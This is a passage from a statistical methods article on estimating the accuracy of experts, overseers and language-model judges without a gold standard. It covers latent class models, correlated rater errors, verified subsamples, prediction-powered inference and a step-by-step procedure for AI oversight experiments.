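Researchers often look for the dependent pair by fitting the independence model and finding pairs whose agreement it reproduces badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this on 504,000 simulated datasets. Each had four tests, of which only the first two shared mistakes, on positive cases. The usual diagnostic plot flagged the correct pair in 12.1% of datasets and the other two tests, whose errors were independent, in 64.9%.

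The plot can point to the wrong pair because the independence model tends to match whichever pair agrees most. In one typical setting, all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the dependent pair agreed on 87% of cases. The fitted model predicted 86% by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. It then predicted that the independent pair would agree on 79% of cases, but they agreed on 82%, so the plot showed a larger mismatch for the independent pair. The same thing happened in the earlier four-rater example with two model judges, where the worst mismatch was between the expert and the overseer.

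The plot was more misleading with more data, flagging the wrong pair in 46.6% of datasets with 500 cases and 80.0% of datasets with 5,000. It worked well in some settings where the two independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. An overseer without specialist knowledge is unlikely to be much more accurate than a current language model, so an oversight experiment would rarely meet that condition.

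The plot was better at showing that something was wrong somewhere, which it did in 74.3% of datasets. With 500 cases, the figure was 58.5%. Two standard tests of overall fit did worse, at 42.1% and 50.7%. Poor fit is also an unreliable guide to how biased the estimates are. In Okkaoglu and colleagues' 2026 simulations, the independence model fitted data based on four HIV tests very badly, yet its accuracy estimates were unbiased. Two of those tests caught more than 99% of infections, so the model could make few errors about who was infected.

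Those simulations also show that knowing the dependence structure can remove bias, but not in every case. In a setting based on four tests for a parasitic disease, the first two tests tended to miss the same positive cases, and so did the last two. A log-linear model with the right interaction terms gave unbiased estimates when the data came from a log-linear or covariance model. It could handle two dependent pairs because the tests shared mistakes only on positive cases. When the data came from a random-effect model instead, the same log-linear model overestimated the sensitivities by 3 to 7 percentage points on average with 2,000 patients.

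Another option is to include a dependence term for every pair of raters and use priors that pull unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked about as well as knowing the right pairs when shared mistakes occurred only on positive cases and the model allowed them only there. In a harder setting, with five tests and terms for both positive and negative cases, only 78.0% of the fits settled on stable estimates. With 5,000 cases, the share fell to between 43% and 59%, depending on the prior. The stable estimates were less biased than those from the independence model, but more biased than those from a model with the right terms.

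In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers doubt that it exists, because a more general model lost little precision in their simulations. Their motivating example had five tests for the bacterial disease melioidosis. With two people and two language-model judges, the advice is hard to follow in full. The data can't determine a dependence term for all six pairs of raters, and leaving some out means deciding which raters share mistakes.

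Researchers who cannot make that decision can still report how much depends on it. Dendukuri and Joseph suggest varying the covariance over a plausible range and seeing how the estimates change. Consider the earlier experiment with one judge, in which the expert and the overseer agreed on 74% of questions, the expert and the judge on 78%, and the overseer and the judge on 77%:

| Assumed phi between overseer and judge | Estimate for the expert | Estimate for the overseer |
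|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 77% |

All four rows fit the data perfectly. Depending on the assumed correlation, the overseer is either almost as accurate as the expert or 17 points less accurate. The true values are close to the third row, but choosing that row requires measuring phi independently, which requires some questions with known answers.

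## Checking against verified answers and choosing different judges

A verified sample is a subset of the items whose true answers come from something more reliable than any rater. The simplest way to use one is to count the expert's mistakes, which takes no latent class model at all. If the expert is 90% accurate, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen verified items has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 percentage points.

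A latent class model is worth the trouble only if it estimates the expert's accuracy better than 100 verified questions do. In the running example, with a 90% expert, an 80% overseer and an 85% judge who all err independently, the three-rater formula needs about 250 unverified questions to match them. With 1,000, its standard error falls to 1.5 points. But if the overseer's and judge's errors are correlated with a phi of only 0.1, the formula's estimate of the expert's accuracy falls to 87.5%. With that bias added to the sampling error, 1,000 unverified questions give an estimate about as accurate as 100 verified ones, and a higher phi makes it less accurate.

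### Where verified answers come from

Tests can prove that a program is flawed (a positive) but not that it is sound (a negative), because they may miss a flaw. A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a formal mathematical statement is true, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. Forecasting questions resolve on their own, as those in Spiro's study did, though researchers have to wait for the answers, and a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong.

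For most expert-level questions, the only option is a panel of experts. Three experts who are each 90% accurate and err independently reach a correct majority 97% of the time, but this figure falls towards 90% as their mistakes overlap more. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that the panel's decision also depends on what information it receives, how it reaches decisions, and how far strong personalities dominate. Seeing a rater's answer can also bias the experts, so they should decide before they see any.

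The choice of items for the panel to discuss also matters. The human labels in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* came from at least two annotators, and another person settled disagreements, so when all the annotators made the same mistake, nobody reviewed it.

Items that are easy to verify probably differ from the rest. Programs with good tests tend to have precise specifications, and questions with formal proofs are unambiguous. Overseers may do better on such items, and raters may share more or fewer mistakes. In Chen's data, phi varied widely between question sets, so a value measured on mathematics is weak evidence of its value on code review. It is safer to draw a random sample from the experiment's own items and determine the correct answer to each, however much effort that takes.

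### Fitting verified and unverified items together

Albert and Dodd had shown that dependence structures are hard to tell apart. In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), they proposed a compromise where researchers verify some of the items but fit the latent class model to all of them.

The fitting procedure changes only slightly. In the expectation step, a verified item gets a probability of 1 or 0 instead of a probability calculated from the raters' answers. The verified items then show directly how often each rater errs and how often two raters err together, which unverified answers don't show.

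Albert and Dodd did this for two models of dependence, the shared random effect and a finite mixture in which some items are so clear that every rater gets them right. Their simulations used six tests that all had the same sensitivity and specificity, and they applied the method to a study of digital radiography for stomach cancer. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. Albert and Dodd also found it easier to choose between the two models once some cases were verified.

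Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, studied a harder case than six equally accurate tests. They used five tests for a parasitic disease, with sensitivities from 60% to 95% and specificities from 45% to 99%. They generated data from three models (independence, a shared random effect and a finite mixture), fitted all three to every dataset, and verified none, 20% or 50% of the cases.

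The worst results came from 250 cases with 8% prevalence and a shared random effect:

| Share verified | Bias in the sensitivity estimates |
|---|---|
| None | From −40 to +20 percentage points |
| 20% | Up to 10 points |

When half the cases were verified, the specificity estimates had little bias, whichever model generated the data and whichever model Koukounari and colleagues fitted. Fitting the wrong model did much less harm than having no verified cases. When 20% were verified, even the correct model had biases about as large as the independence model's.

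The remaining bias at 20% is expected, because verifying 50 of 250 cases at 8% prevalence yields only about four positives, which is very little evidence about sensitivity. The bias was much smaller with 1,000 cases. A target number of verified positives and negatives is therefore a better basis for planning than a percentage of cases. *Assessing Binary Measurement Systems* (2016) reports that verifying as few as 10% of parts in industrial inspection performs comparably to verifying all of them, but in that study one system measured each part repeatedly, so the figure may not apply to a mixed panel of people and models.

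When Zhang and Martinez tested verification on language models, revealing the true labels of 10% of items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points where the language model was better than chance, and from 27.3 to 4.0 where it was not. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items so that the share of correct responses among them was close to the share in the full set, which a researcher without an answer key could not do. The labels did not help classify the remaining items individually, but they removed the label-swapping problem, so the statistical model no longer has to assume that a judge does better than chance.

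### Using a model judge only to reduce variance

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines verified items with cheap model answers and makes no assumption about how anyone errs. Let s be 1 when the expert's answer is true and 0 when it is false, and let s̃ be 1 when the expert's answer matches the judge's. The estimate of the expert's accuracy is

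(average of s̃ on the unverified items) + (average of s − s̃ on the verified items).

Suppose the expert agrees with the judge on 78% of 1,000 unverified questions. On 100 verified questions, the expert is right on 88 and agrees with the judge on 75. Using the judge as the answer key therefore understates the expert's accuracy by about 13 points, and the corrected estimate is 78 + 13 = 91%. If the verified questions are a random sample, this correction is right on average, regardless of why the judge makes mistakes or which raters share them.

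The judge affects only the precision. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that, with unlimited model answers and the best weighting of the two sources, the method multiplies the effective number of verified items by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. They also prove that no other unbiased estimator using the same scores can do better. For the 90% expert and an 85% judge with independent errors, ρ² is 0.26, so 100 verified items are worth at most 135 and the standard error falls from 3 points to 2.6. If the expert's and judge's errors have a phi of 0.2, the 100 items are worth only 119. Shared mistakes make the judge less useful here, but they don't bias the result.

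Dorner and colleagues' main theorem limits the saving. When the judge is no more accurate than whatever it helps to evaluate, the multiplier is at most 2. The theorem has several conditions:

- The score is binary.
- Researchers choose the verified items uniformly at random.
- The two scores, s and s̃, agree at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated party is right.

On two-option questions, the rate at which the scores agree equals the judge's accuracy. With more options, the rate can be higher because the scores also agree when the expert and the judge choose different wrong answers.

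Dorner and colleagues wrote about evaluating language models, but their proof uses only the scores, so it applies equally to people. For an expert who is 90% accurate, a judge that is no more accurate than the expert can at most double the usefulness of the verified items. A current model may well be more accurate than an overseer, so this limit may not apply to overseers. For the overseer who is 80% accurate, an 85% accurate judge makes 100 verified items as useful as about 160 without a judge, and a 95% accurate judge makes them as useful as about 370. For the expert, the 95% accurate judge would make them as useful as about 250. These figures all assume independent errors.

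The savings were modest in practice. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped somewhat, but the multiplier was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose an expert is 90% accurate, and a judge gives the expert's answer on 90% of questions, regardless of whether the expert is right. The judge is 82% accurate, and its rate of agreement with the expert equals the expert's true accuracy. But its answers add nothing to the verified sample, because they carry no information about which of the expert's answers are wrong.

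Zhang and Martinez regard prediction-powered inference and latent class models as complements. Prediction-powered inference needs fewer assumptions when researchers have a random verified sample and want only an overall rate. Latent class models also estimate the judge's error rates and give a probability for each item.

### Which items to verify

Verifying only the items on which the raters disagree gives biased estimates. Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) advise against it in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* for this reason.

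In the running example, the bias comes from questions that the expert and the overseer both answer wrongly. They disagree on 260 of 1,000 two-option questions, and verification would show that the expert is right on 180 of these and the overseer on 80. If the researchers assume that the other 740 answers are correct, they get accuracies of 92% for the expert and 82% for the overseer. Both estimates are two points too high, because the two people share a wrong answer on 20 questions. If they shared 60 wrong answers, both estimates would be six points too high.

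The difference in accuracy between the two people is still exactly right, however, because questions on which both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to it. A researcher who only wants to know how far the overseer falls short of the expert can therefore verify only the questions on which the two disagree. With 100 verified disagreements, the estimate of the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 5 points from 100 items chosen at random.

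To estimate the accuracies themselves, researchers need some verified items from every pattern of agreement. They can verify some patterns more heavily than others as long as they weight the results by how common each pattern is. Suppose they verify 25 items from each of the four patterns:

| Pattern | Share of all items | Expert right, of 25 verified (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 61.5% | 24.9 |
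| Expert alone | 9.5% | 7.1 |
| Overseer alone | 16.5% | 23.2 |
| Model judge alone | 12.5% | 21.6 |

The unweighted average is 77%, which is far too low because the sample includes so many items on which the expert stands alone. Weighting each row by its share of all items gives the correct 90%. The next table compares the precision of this design with the alternatives:

| Method | Standard error | Needs independent errors? |
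|---|---|---|
| Counting mistakes on 100 random verified items | 3.0 points | No |
| Prediction-powered inference, adding the judge's answers to 1,000 items | 2.6 points | No |
| 25 verified items per pattern, weighted over 1,000 items | 1.8 points | No |
| Three-rater formula on 1,000 unverified items | 1.5 points | Yes |

Verifying by pattern is nearly as precise as the three-rater formula, and it stays unbiased when raters share mistakes. Dorner and colleagues' limit does not apply because the researchers no longer choose the verified items uniformly. In this design, the model judge mainly helps find the items most worth checking.

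The precision depends on how many of the unanimous answers are wrong. One wrong answer among the 25 verified unanimous items lowers the expert's estimated accuracy by 2.5 points. If the raters may share many misconceptions, more of the verification budget should go to items on which they all agree.

Automatic methods for choosing items can also miss errors that the judges share. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, score how risky each verdict from a panel of models is, without using labels. The score combines how divided the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others would predict, and how much the verdict changes under variations such as reordering the options. On MMLU, the panel's majority was wrong on 23% of items overall but on only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On human preferences between chatbot answers, the figures were 34%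 and about 20%. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that the component measuring division can stay low when the judges confidently share an error. Researchers can therefore group items by risk score instead of by agreement pattern, but they still have to verify some of the items that appear safe.

Sometimes researchers can't control which items get verified, or the verification can be wrong. In *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias*, Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues correct for both problems in one model, though the model's results partly depend on the priors.

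### Choosing judges whose mistakes differ

The verified sample also shows which judges make the same mistakes as the other raters, since phi can be calculated from a record of whether each rater was right or wrong on each item. But with 100 verified items, a phi of 0.21 between the overseer and the judge has a standard error of about 0.12, because the two are expected to be wrong together on only six items. Using the measured phi in the three-rater formula would leave an uncertainty of more than four percentage points in the expert's accuracy, while counting the expert's mistakes on the same 100 items would leave three. A measured phi is therefore more useful for rejecting an unsuitable judge than for correcting the estimates.

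A less accurate judge can be the better choice if its errors are more independent. For example, with 1,000 questions and a judge that is 85% accurate, whose errors have a phi correlation of 0.21 with the overseer's, the formula's estimate of the expert's accuracy is typically off by about five percentage points, counting both bias and chance. With a judge that is only 75% accurate but has a phi of 0.05, the typical error is about three points.

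Low correlation also matters more than the number of judges. Three judges with a mean phi of 0.10 have an effective number of 2.5, compared with 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. Three such judges may be hard to find, because few pairs of capable models have a phi that low.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, propose better ways to identify models that are unusually alike. They audited 18 models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two measures. The first is how much more often two models fail together than each question's difficulty would predict, with more weight on easy questions. The second is how much more often they choose the same wrong option than that option's popularity among the other models would predict.

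Kuai and colleagues then had three of the models grade the others' answers. They measured each judge's bias toward a particular model as how much less trustworthy the judge's approval was for that model than for models in general. They calculated the similarity measures on biology and psychology questions and the grading bias on law and business questions. The rank correlation between similarity and bias was 0.51 for the first measure and 0.52 for the second, but only 0.06 for the plain correlation between answers. On mathematics problems without answer options, the correlations for the two new measures were 0.44 and 0.46. Similarity measured on one set of questions therefore moderately predicts grading bias on another. The first measure also depends on how heavily it weights easy questions. With no extra weight, its correlation on the mathematics problems falls to 0.03.

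These measures suit the task of choosing one model to grade another's answers. For a blind judge in a latent class model, plain phi, calculated separately for positive and negative items, is more relevant, because mistakes that raters share because a question is hard bias the accuracy estimates just as shared misconceptions do.

Kuai and colleagues also used their measures to reweight the votes of the three judges. They set the weights on 500 questions with known answers and tested them on another 500:

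| Method | Accuracy | Share of approved answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Weights based on accuracy and dependence | 88.2% | 89.6% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Accounting for dependence adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be chance. Three judges have little redundancy to remove, so a larger panel might benefit more. Kuai and colleagues add that their measurements are a snapshot because developers keep changing the models, so researchers should measure dependence again whenever they change a judge.

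### A procedure for an oversight experiment

1. Collect blind answers from the expert, the overseers and two or three model judges on every item. Use judges other than the overseers' AI assistant, and include an unassisted control group if possible.
2. Group the items by their pattern of agreement. Choose items to verify at random within each group, including the unanimous one, and record how many items each group contains. About 100 verified items would be a useful minimum when positives and negatives are equally common, and rare positives require more.
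3. Have adjudicators settle those items without seeing the raters' answers, using tests or proofs where they apply.
4. Estimate each person's accuracy from the verified items, weighted by the size of each group. This is the main estimate, because it does not assume independent errors.
5. Measure phi between every pair of raters on the verified items, with the same weights. Drop judges whose mistakes clearly overlap with the overseer's or the expert's, even if they are the most accurate.
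6. Fit a latent class model to all the items, with the verified answers fixed and a dependence term for any pair that appears to share mistakes. If its estimates differ from the main ones by more than chance allows, trust the main ones.
7. Repeat the latent class estimates over a range of plausible values of phi, and report the whole range.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 study of software that reads brain scans, is a good model for the last step. It recalculates the software's accuracy for a grid of assumptions about how often the radiologists' consensus is right. It then draws 50,000 random combinations of assumptions, discards those that imply negative numbers of patients, and reports how many remain.

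The same approach works for phi. In the earlier example with one judge, the expert's estimated accuracy rises from 85% as the assumed phi increases from zero. Any phi above 0.37 is impossible, because the expert would have to be more than 100% accurate. A phi of 0.21 measured on 100 verified items, with a standard error of 0.12, rules out almost nothing between 0 and 0.37, so the latent class model alone would put the expert's accuracy anywhere from 85% to 100%. Counting the expert's mistakes on the same items gives a narrower range of 84% to 96%, and verifying by pattern narrows it to about 86% to 94%.

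Without verified items, the sensitivity analysis is the only check left. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, consider at least partial verification "undoubtedly" the best way to evaluate tests of unknown accuracy. Failing that, they recommend fitting several models with different assumptions and examining how much the conclusions change. In their simulations, all four models they compared tended to err in the same direction when the data included cases that every test classified correctly, so agreement between models doesn't show that their estimates are right.
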